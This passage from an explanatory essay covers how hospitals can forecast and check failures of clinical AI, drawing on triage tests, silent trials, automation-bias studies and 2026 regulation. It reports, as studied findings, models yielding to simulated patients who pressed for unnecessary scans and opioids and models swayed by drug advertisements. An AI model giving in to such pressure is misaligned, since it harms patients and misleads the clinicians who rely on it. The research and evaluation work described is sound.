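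A model that stays in one category isn't necessarily safe, since it may choose the harmful action all ten times. Ten safe answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. The table shows how often a case would pass a test if its runs were independent.

| True share of harmful answers | Chance that one run looks safe | Chance that ten runs all look safe | Harmful answers per 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
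| 1% | 99% | 90% | 10 |
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 50 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 100 |
| 30% | 70% | 3% | 300 |

The experiment produced more than 10 million outputs from only 601 cases, 501 of which were variants of 50 templates. Repeated runs give precise results for these cases but little information about other types of case. The paper describes the work as a proof of concept that doesn't estimate risk in deployed systems. The results do support the narrower forecast that a reminder will probably make a similar open-weight model follow unsafe instructions less often. A hospital that tries a reminder should also count how often it makes the model question instructions that were fine.

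### The ChatGPT Health triage test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each version had 16 variants that differed in the patient's race, sex and other details, which gave 960 replies in total. The model had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

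The result that attracted the most attention was that the model under-triaged 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. That figure is 33 of 64 replies, and all 64 came from two scenarios. It excludes four classic emergencies that Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their supplement.

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with test results and vital signs | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
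|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Anaphylaxis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Tear in the aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Across all six emergencies, the model under-triaged the patient in 33 of 192 replies, or 17%. The paper's abstract describes an inverted U, with accuracy lowest for the mildest and the most urgent cases. Adding the four classic emergencies raises accuracy at the urgent end from 48% to 83%. This removes the drop there, since accuracy was 77% for patients who should see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

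Neither 52% nor 17% predicts how the model will handle a seventh emergency. The rates for the six scenarios range from 0% to 88%. If they were a random sample of emergencies, a rough 95% interval for the average rate would run from 0 to about 54%, and the 192 replies would hardly narrow it, because they repeat the same six situations. (They weren't a random sample either. The researchers chose them.)

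The test provides much better evidence of how the model fails. Ramaswamy and colleagues distinguish emergencies with unmistakable signs from those in which the danger is that the illness will get worse. The model did badly only on the second kind. In the asthma case, several replies cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, although the test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. In the ketoacidosis case, the model sent every patient to the emergency department when it was given only the symptoms, but when it also had laboratory results, it told five of 16 to wait. Some of those replies cited normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring. A forecaster could predict that the model will under-triage patients who are getting worse but still have some normal findings, and test this on new cases.

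Something similar happened with a message that directs people at risk of suicide to crisis support. It appeared in all 16 variants of a case in which the patient had thought of a method, but in none of the 16 when the case also included laboratory results and vital signs. Few people drawing up a list of hazards would have thought to include that normal blood tests could make the message disappear.

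The study shows that the failure was possible and, for asthma described in this way, very common, but it doesn't show how often such failures would happen among people who use ChatGPT Health. The prompt required the model to answer with one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. In a real conversation, the model might have asked about breathing and changed its advice, or the patient might have left out the one fact that made the case urgent.

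### False claims in clinical notes

A language model that summarises records can also repeat other people's mistakes. Omar and colleagues tested this by putting fabricated medical information into hospital discharge notes, invented cases and social media posts. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center, they ran 3.4 million prompts on 20 models, including some built for medicine. Dennstädt names GPT-4o, Llama-3 and Gemma among the 20 in *Medical False Statements*.

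*Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the models accepted errors in realistic discharge notes more often than errors in social media posts. This is a problem for hospitals, whose records look like discharge notes. Susceptibility also varied greatly between models. Science-Based Medicine gives a rate of up to 64% for the small Gemma-3-4B-it, while the moderately sized gpt-oss-20B was the least susceptible. Larger models generally did better, but medically trained models were often worse than general-purpose ones, so a buyer who took medical training as a sign of safety could easily have picked the wrong model.

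These rates measure how often the model accepts a false claim when a note contains one. To forecast failures, a hospital also needs to know how many of its notes contain false claims, which it can estimate by checking a random sample. Suppose it summarises 10,000 notes a year, 100 of them contain an error that matters, the model repeats 40% of these errors, and staff catch half of the repeats. Twenty errors would get through. If only ten notes contained such an error, two would get through at the same rates.

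Prompts can change a model's error rate. In an experiment that put imaginary diseases and tests into clinical cases, adding a one-line caution to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's error rate from 53% to 23% (Medical Economics, 2025). A test result therefore applies to the model and its instructions together, and a vendor who edits the instructions has changed the product even if the model stays the same.

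### Errors of context

A model's answer can be medically correct in general but wrong for the particular patient. Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) call this a contextual error, meaning a plausible output that misses critical information about the patient or the situation. For example, a model might recommend a standard painkiller to someone whose kidneys are failing, or a scan tomorrow morning to someone who lives five hours from the nearest scanner. Their paper, *One Patient, Many Contexts*, later appeared in *Nature Medicine* as *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts*.

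TUN's *Why Most Medical AI Fails in Clinics* reports that Marinka Zitnik, the senior researcher, traces many of these errors to training data that lack information clinicians rely on, and considers the problem a broad limitation of all types of medical AI. To address it, the paper proposes that future systems use context switching, in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the patient's biology, the disease or the care setting while it is answering, without retraining. The paper doesn't measure how often any current model makes contextual errors, so a forecaster can use it to decide where to look for them but not to assign a probability.

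One way to look for failures is to write pairs of cases that differ in a single fact. In some pairs, that fact should change the answer, as kidney failure should change the choice of painkiller. A model that recommends the same drug to everybody would be right in half of these cases but would never get both cases in a pair right. Scoring by pairs therefore makes this failure easier to detect than scoring each case separately.

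In the other kind of pair, the fact should make no difference. One such fact in the ChatGPT Health test was a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor. In borderline cases, where two neighbouring levels of urgency were acceptable, the remark raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. In clear-cut urgent cases, it did not increase under-triage. Race and sex had no statistically significant effect, but this is weak reassurance. In the clear-cut cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues estimated that the odds of under-triage for Black patients were 1.96 times those for white patients. The 95% interval ran from 0.51 to 7.53, which is compatible with halved odds or a very large disparity.

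### When people use the model

A test in which researchers write the questions leaves out the user. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest study so far of the public using language models for medical decisions. According to CancerConnect's *Are AI Chatbots Safe for Medical Advice?*, researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to groups and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what to do in ten common scenarios. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

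When given the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. The journal's release, from Nature Asia, is titled *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026).

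Participants left out details that the model needed, and they didn't always pick the right suggestion when a reply also contained wrong ones. A forecast of how often they would name the condition, based on testing the models alone, would have been off by 60 percentage points. The researchers also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model, which is far cheaper, but the simulations didn't predict the failures of real people either.

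Doctors using a model can also be less accurate than the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. The doctors with access to GPT-4 seem to have ignored good advice. The opposite problem, relying too much on bad advice, is one to test for before and during a model's first use.

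Both trials used models that their developers have since replaced. A newer model might narrow the gap by asking better questions and giving clearer replies. But its exam results can't show whether it does, because the models in the Oxford trial already did well without a user. Only a new trial with people could show that, and it would take longer than some versions stay on sale.

### Rating the question and the model

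An average error rate doesn't help a doctor decide whether to trust an answer to the question in hand. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, proposed a way to predict success on each question separately. Their system, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), works in three steps:

1. Rate the question from 0 to 5 on each of 18 scales, such as how much reasoning, attention or specialist knowledge it demands. A language model does the rating, using written rules.
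2. Run the model on many rated questions. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.
3. Train a simple predictor on the ratings and results, then use it to estimate the chance of success on a new question from its ratings alone.

Suppose, for example, that a model's ability on one scale is 3.5 and its chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (ability − demand))). The chance is 73% for a question with a demand of 3, 27% for a demand of 4 and 5% for a demand of 5. A hospital could send the last two questions to a doctor before running the model, whereas a confidence score is available only afterward.

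The researchers rated about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks and profiled 15 models. The predictor was right about 88% of the time for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, and it performed better on unfamiliar kinds of question than predictors that work directly from the text. The 88% should be compared with the accuracy of predicting success every time, which would be 80% for a model that answers 80% of questions correctly.

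These were mostly exam-style questions with known answers, and the medical evidence for the idea is still indirect. The ChatGPT Health results are partly encouraging. Someone who rated the six emergencies by how much they depend on judging the course of an illness would have put asthma and ketoacidosis at the top, and those were the only two the model under-triaged. The rating wouldn't have explained why the model failed in 88% of the asthma replies and 16% of the ketoacidosis replies. It also wouldn't have predicted that laboratory results would make the advice on ketoacidosis worse. (This is hindsight in any case, since the researchers already knew the results when they published the distinction.)

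In a proper medical test, researchers would rate new cases and record a probability of success for each before running the model, then check those probabilities against the results. The predictor would have to be more accurate than two simple alternatives, the model's overall success rate and its own stated confidence, which the triage prompt requested for every reply. It would also need to work on messages that patients wrote themselves. The scenario in the Oxford trial was the same for everyone, but a participant who left out the key symptom in effect asked the model a harder question.

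Predicting some failures may require separate scales. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 models for care that guidelines advise against. Across 1,875 encounters, the rate at which individual models gave in ranged from 0% to 100%. Overall, the models agreed to 38.8% of requests for unnecessary scans and 25.0% of requests for opioids, and the patients' choice of persuasion tactic made little difference. General capability poorly predicted which models would resist, so a predictor that rated only knowledge and reasoning would have missed much of the difference between them.

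### Whether better models make forecasts unnecessary

If newer models make few dangerous errors, a hospital might reasonably buy the latest one without trying to predict its failures. In triage, the best support for this view comes from *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which asked three models about breathing problems and collected 150 replies from each, including 50 about high-risk situations.

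| Measure | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or acceptable urgency, all replies | 88.7% | 82.0% | 75.3% |
| Under-triage, all replies | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Under-triage, high-risk replies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| All warning signs recognised, high-risk replies | 88% | 78% | 68% |

ChatGPT-5.5's high-risk rate of 8% is far below the 88% for asthma in the test of ChatGPT Health, which ran on an earlier OpenAI model in January. The difference doesn't measure progress, because the two studies used different cases and prompts. Measuring progress would require running ChatGPT-5.5 on the original asthma scenario. The 8% is also imprecise, since it comes from four errors in 50 replies and has a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%.

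Other results support this. The older model recognised all four classic emergencies every time, and larger models generally resisted false claims better. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that every model they evaluated gave more urgent referrals as the urgency of the question rose, though a model can do this and still send home some patients who need emergency care.

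The evidence on the other side is strongest where the failure doesn't come from a lack of knowledge. *SycoEval-EM* is one example, and *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes another, in which researchers gave 12 models 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of replies that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The models had the same medical knowledge with and without the advertisement, so testing that knowledge would not have revealed the effect. A hospital can predict whether it will have this problem by asking the vendor whether advertisements or sponsored text can reach the model.

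UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that even advanced models fall short on key measures of safety and trustworthiness in medicine. This finding is weaker evidence in this dispute, because a model can fall short of a standard and still be much better than its predecessor.

Better models will probably make some forecasts unnecessary, starting with those about missing knowledge and textbook emergencies. They are less likely to remove the need to forecast failures that occur when a patient leaves out a symptom, a note contains an error or a user insists on an opioid, because those failures depend on the people and text around the model. A lower error rate also makes the remaining errors harder to find. At an 8% error rate, a hospital would see about four failures in 50 high-risk cases. At 0.5%, it would need about 800 such cases to see four, and the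 vendor might replace the model before the hospital had collected them.

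## Checking a forecast before and during first use

A hospital that waits for errors to build up in normal use learns about them from its patients. It can check a forecast sooner, and at much less risk, with a silent trial, in which the model runs on live patients while its output stays hidden from the people who treat them. A sensible order is:

1. Write the forecast down, date it and give a copy to someone outside the project.
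2. Fix the label, the measures, the number of cases and the results that would stop the trial.
3. Run the silent trial.
4. Compare the results with the forecast and look for the cause of any large difference.
5. Switch the model on in a small part of the hospital, with new measures and new stopping rules.

Investigators sometimes set pass marks without first making a forecast. IDx-DR reads photographs of the retina for eye damage caused by diabetes. Its investigators decided in advance that success meant a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, according to *A normative framework for artificial intelligence as a sociotechnical system in healthcare* (McCradden, Joshi and colleagues, 2023). These pass marks define acceptable performance, which can differ from the performance a forecaster expects. If the pass mark for sensitivity is 75% and the forecast is 80% to 88%, a model with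 a sensitivity of 77% passes but falls below the forecast. The forecaster has therefore misunderstood something about the model or the hospital, and the same misunderstanding could cause more harm on the next ward.

### Comparing the result with the forecast

Suppose 2% of patients at a new hospital go to intensive care, and we forecast with 95% certainty that the ward score's sensitivity there will be between 0.80 and 0.88. The table shows two possible silent trials.

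| Patients in the trial | Cases | Cases found | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Can it refute the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 50 | 36 | 0.72 (0.58–0.83) | No |
| 10,000 | 200 | 144 | 0.72 (0.65–0.78) | Yes |

The smaller trial's interval overlaps the forecast, but the result is also compatible with a sensitivity of 0.60, so the forecast could be right or badly wrong. The larger trial's interval ends below 0.80, so the forecast was too optimistic.

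The hospital can calculate in advance how likely a trial is to detect such an error. If the true sensitivity is 0.72, the whole interval will lie below 0.80 in about a third of trials with 50 cases and about three quarters of trials with 200. With 1,000 eligible patients a month, the larger trial takes ten months.

False alarms take much less time to check, because most patients don't go to intensive care. Suppose the forecast also says that the score will flag 8% to 10% of the patients who don't. About 2,450 of the first 2,500 patients are in this group. If the score flags 294 of them, or 12%, the interval runs from 10.8% to 13.3%, which refutes this part of the forecast after two and a half months.

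Before the trial starts, the hospital should also check whether the forecast's range is too narrow. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.84 with an interval of 0.80 to 0.88 would take about 320 local cases, so a forecaster who gives that range is claiming to know as much as a test of that size would show.

No patient depends on the model during a silent trial, but running a broken one for ten months is pointless. The hospital might stop and look for a fault if the score flags 11 or fewer of the first 20 cases. A score with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would trigger this rule by chance about 1% of the time, and one whose sensitivity had dropped to 0.50 would trigger it about 75% of the time. The hospital also has to choose the checkpoints in advance, because checking every week and stopping at the first bad result would end many trials of good models.

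### What silent trials have caught

The best-documented case comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some infants with hydronephrosis, a swollen kidney that doesn't drain properly, need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of running a model that predicts from ultrasound images which kidneys will need it.

| Test | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
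|---|---|---|---|
| Random 20% of the original images | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with age and side of the body added to the model | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial, with the image files converted | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney, so it would have scored perfectly if sensitivity had been the only measure.

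The model failed on the new images mainly because the file format had changed from processed JPEG to PNG. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model, the AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.84. They had first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right (42%, compared with 36%). Both differences were statistically significant, but adding age and side to the model barely helped.

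A test on archived JPEGs could not have revealed this. The four-phase framework in Clinical Leader (2026) lets a hospital run the first phase on historical records or in silent mode, but only a silent trial tests the route that data will take to the model. Kwong and colleagues report no forecast of the failure, and they looked for explanations after seeing the drop. A forecaster who followed one image from the scanner to the model might have noticed the change of format, though probably few would have expected it to matter so much.

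The repaired model also performs less well than its AUROC suggests. Its specificity was 52%, so it flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. The subgroup results are based on very little data. Kwong and colleagues report a sensitivity of 100% in girls, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but the second silent trial contained only six observations of obstructed kidneys in girls. A standard confidence interval for six out of six starts at 61%. For children with both kidneys swollen, the reported sensitivity of 100% is based on a single obstructed kidney.

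Other silent trials have followed a model for longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that predicted length of stay for 1,052 admissions to Great Ormond Street Hospital in London between January and June 2024. Staff could not see the predictions, and the researchers analysed the results month by month. About 175 admissions a month would be enough to reveal a broken data feed, but an outcome that affects 2% of patients would occur only three or four times a month.

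*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which covers devices that read eye images, reports that the highest level of published evidence for two of them, SELENA+ and Medios AI, is a silent prospective study.

A silent trial can check more than accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also recording missing data, delays and how often the model is run on patients it wasn't built for. A hospital can measure these without waiting for patient outcomes, so it can compare them with the forecast within days. When an outcome takes months to observe, *AI as an intervention* suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with it.

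Hospitals still run these trials in different ways. CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is developing consensus standards for them, according to the University of Adelaide's *Project CANAIRI*. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025), CANAIRI members argue for local evaluation.

### Repeating the test at every hospital

In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose that hospitals test models locally as a routine, rather than treat external validation as the decisive test. An external validation describes only one place and period, and it often uses whatever dataset is available. Under the proposal, each hospital first tests the model on its own past patients and then runs it silently. The hospital adjusts the model using data from the silent phase and keeps retesting it for as long as it is in use. Technology companies already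 manage their models in a similar way.

The argument is strongest for models with what Youssef and colleagues call operational inputs, which describe how a hospital delivers care, such as the antibiotic orders in the first Epic sepsis model. A model that relies on them shouldn't be expected to work everywhere, and Youssef and colleagues would be suspicious of a readmission model that did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

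They also consider whether a hospital could skip the local test if the model had worked on similar patients elsewhere. They answer that nobody has a validated measure of similarity, and that two hospitals with similar patients may have different equipment and workflows. The kidney model's case supports this, since comparing patients would not have revealed a change of file format.

The obvious objection to checking a forecast is the work involved, which depends mostly on how outcomes are labelled. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, lists scarce resources and delayed outcomes among the reasons hospitals struggle to measure a model's performance directly. A computer can count transfers to intensive care, but if a clinician has to read every record to establish the outcome, 10,000 records at five minutes each take more than 800 hours.

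Reading the records of all flagged patients but only a random sample of the rest may save little work when estimating sensitivity. Suppose the ward score flags 1,124 of 10,000 patients, and 144 of those are true cases. Reviewers then read 1,000 of the other 8,876 records and find six missed cases. This implies about 53 missed cases among all unflagged patients and a sensitivity of 0.73, with an interval from roughly 0.55 to 0.86. The reviewers have read 2,124 records, and their estimate of sensitivity is slightly less precise than if they had read 2,500 consecutive records.

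Small hospitals take longer to collect enough cases. With 100 eligible patients a month and a prevalence of 2%, a hospital sees 24 cases a year and needs more than eight years to collect 200. It can pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but then the test is no longer really local. Repeating the check also adds false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a hospital that checks quarterly for three years has a 46% chance of at least one, even if nothing has changed.

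Adjusting the model also uses up data. Youssef and colleagues cite a study in which a few weeks of records from early in the pandemic were enough to adapt a general deterioration model to COVID-19 patients. But an adjusted model needs a new test, on patients whose records weren't used to adjust it. Kwong and colleagues ran a second silent trial for this reason. A hospital with 24 cases a year would probably have too few to both adjust a model and retest it.

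Given these objections, a small hospital should probably begin with checks that need few cases, such as whether inputs arrive on time and what share of patients the model flags. The objections don't make a single external validation any better.

### How staff respond to the model

Staff don't see the model's output during a silent trial, so the trial can't show how they will respond to it. Suppose a silent trial finds that the ward score correctly flags 80 of every 100 patients who will need intensive care. If staff read 70% of such alerts in time once the score is in use, and act on 75% of the ones they read, only 42 of the 100 will get earlier help.

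A model's effectiveness can depend on people whom nobody thinks of as part of it. McCradden, Joshi and colleagues cite research on Sepsis Watch, a warning system that relied heavily on nurses who urged the treating teams to respond. At a hospital without nurses in that role, the same model could get the same result in a silent trial and do much less good. *TRIAGE*, which discusses how to evaluate diagnostic AI, adds alert fatigue and extra work to the harms that only a trial with visible output can measure.

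Staff may also trust the model too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers have measured it in several experiments by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review from October 2026, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* tested a tool that helps clinicians diagnose autism. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

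| Clinicians | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Clinicians diagnosing autism | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| Physicians using GPT-4o | 84.9% | 73.3% (three of six recommendations wrong) |

The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and critically evaluating its output, so a hospital can't assume that training will solve the problem. About 70% consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The adjusted difference between the groups was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average appears to cover all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably about twice as large.

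All four comparisons set wrong advice against right advice, so part of each gap is the benefit of right advice. The figures don't show how the clinicians would have done with no advice. In the mammography study, readers first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. A hospital whose model is wrong less often than that would see less harm overall, though staff might check its advice less carefully.

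*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* comes closer to what a hospital needs, because it measured the same people before and after they saw the AI's opinion of an X-ray. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the figures were 13.0 and 9.6. At those rates, students would gain on average from any AI that was right more than about 42% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 points over all images but fell by 3.4 points on the images that showed disease, so a forecast of average accuracy would have missed the harm to patients who were ill.

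Warnings can reduce over-reliance. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The deliberate errors may also have been easy for the other models to spot, since those models would probably be more likely to miss an error that all the models tend to make.

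A hospital can run a similar experiment before it goes live. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used virtual patients to test whether a voice-based assistant improved diagnoses and whether it led to over-reliance. One of the affiliations listed on the paper is an AI company. In a simulation, testers can deliberately give wrong advice, which would be indefensible with real patients.

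### Beginning limited live use

Live use should start on one or two wards, with a named person who can switch the model off. The forecast for this stage is about how staff will behave, and might be that they will read 60% to 80% of alerts within 15 minutes. This is quick to check because alerts are far more common than cases. The ward score flags about one patient in nine, so about 900 patients will produce 100 alerts. If staff read 45 of those 100 in time, the 95% interval is 36% to 55%, and the hospital knows that its workflow forecast was wrong.

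Override rates are harder to interpret, because staff who rarely overrule the model may be right to agree with it or may have stopped checking. A reviewer can tell which by counting how often staff followed the model in cases where it was wrong.

Once clinicians are using the model, the hospital should interpret its measured accuracy more cautiously than during the silent trial, because treatment prompted by the model now changes the outcomes. It should keep the silent trial's results as a baseline and set stopping rules for problems it can measure without distortion from treatment, such as missing inputs, unread alerts and serious harm after wrong advice.

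### Scoring forecasters over many models

One result is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. A hospital group or regulator can compare forecasts with outcomes across many models, counting how many failures the forecaster foresaw and how many warnings were false alarms, and checking whether the stated certainty matched what happened.

Suppose a forecaster gives, for each of 40 models, the chance that its sensitivity at a new hospital will fall below an agreed limit.

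| Stated chance of failure | Models | Failures expected | Failures that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 2 | 3 |
| 40% | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | 5 |

If any forecast above 50% counts as a warning, the forecaster warned about ten models, and five of them failed. Twelve models failed in all, so the forecaster foresaw 42% of the failures, and half of the warnings were false alarms. The 80% forecasts were overconfident. If each of the ten models had really had an 80% chance of failing, the chance that five or fewer would fail was only about 3%.

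The Brier score combines these things in one number. It is the average, over all the models, of the squared difference between the stated probability of failure and the outcome, which is 1 if the model failed and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. This forecaster scores 0.21, the same as someone who said 30% for every model. (That comparison is a little unfair, because nobody knew beforehand that 30% would fail.) The forecaster could tell the risky models from the safe ones, but overstating the difference cancelled the benefit. Saying 50% instead of 80% for the last ten models would have lowered the score to 0.19.

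A count of correct forecasts can mislead for several reasons. A hospital that rejects every model with a bad forecast will never learn which of those forecasts were wrong, so it should also run silent trials of some rejected models. If a warning leads the hospital to repair a fault, it should score the forecast on results from before the repair. Someone who didn't write the forecast should judge whether the predicted mechanism was right, using rules agreed beforehand. Five models that fail because of the same laboratory outage provide closer to one piece of evidence than five.

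Dated, public forecasts would make it possible to score forecasters. Developers could register failure forecasts before a silent trial, as researchers already do with plans for clinical trials. For example, the protocol and analysis plan for the GPT-4o trial in Pakistan, *Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025), is dated 28 May 2025, and the trial began on 20 June. A pass mark like IDx-DR's is easier to find, but it can't be used to score a forecaster because it doesn't include a probability or a failure mechanism.

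### What the rules require in late 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates only some clinical AI models as medical devices (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). In August 2025, it issued final guidance on planned changes to those devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, and changes covered by the plan then don't each need a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to the model and how it will assess them, whereas most of the failures in the earlier sections began with something the hospital or its patients did. Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents create no legally enforceable duties.

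The FDA's broader guidance on the life cycle of AI devices has been a draft since January 2025. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* says that under this guidance developers are encouraged, and increasingly expected, to monitor performance after sale and look for drift. MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that the FDA still planned to issue a final version, which is on the lower-priority "B-list" of the agency's agenda.

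In January 2024, the American health IT office published a separate rule (ONC, 2024) on decision support inside certified health record software, including models that the FDA doesn't regulate. According to Healthcare Dive, users must be able to see how a tool should be used, its known risks and inappropriate uses, and how its developer maintains it. These disclosures would have helped a hospital ask about the first Epic model's label and inputs.

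Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) describes a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would cut back these disclosures, which ASTP/ONC calls "model cards". In late August 2026, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* still presented their complete removal as a proposal. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* adds that the rule would also remove related risk-management requirements, and that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. That objection is reasonable where nobody reads the disclosures, but without them a hospital would have to negotiate with each vendor for the same information.

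A 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act postponed the Act's stricter duties for high-risk systems. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices and diagnostic tests, and 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III.

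Device makers had wanted to meet the AI requirements through existing device law alone. After EU lawmakers reached a political agreement on the amendment on 7 May, the makers' trade association, MedTech Europe (2026), complained that industrial AI got an exemption and medical devices did not. Makers will therefore have to meet the Act's duties, including monitoring after sale, as well as the existing device rules (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates key implications for medtech*), although the European Commission will be able to limit duplicate requirements.

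None of the requirements described here calls for a failure forecast. Article 9 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers to identify and evaluate known and reasonably foreseeable risks. But a provider can do that with a hazard list for the product as a whole. The provider doesn't have to forecast how likely the model is to fail at a particular hospital, in which patients and by how much, or to compare such a forecast with the results. A hospital that wants a forecast it can check has to ask for one, ideally before it signs the contract, when it can also insist on a silent trial.
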